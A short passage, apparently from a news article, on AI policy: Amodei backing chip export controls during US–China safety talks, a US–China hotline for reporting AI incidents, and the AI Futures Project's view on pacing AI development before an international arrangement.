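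Amodei wants to protect that advantage by keeping strict export controls on chips while the United States negotiates with China about safety. He welcomed the Trump administration's decision in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The AI Futures Project thinks pacing within the United States is worthwhile despite the threat from China, but recommends replacing it with an international arrangement as soon as possible.
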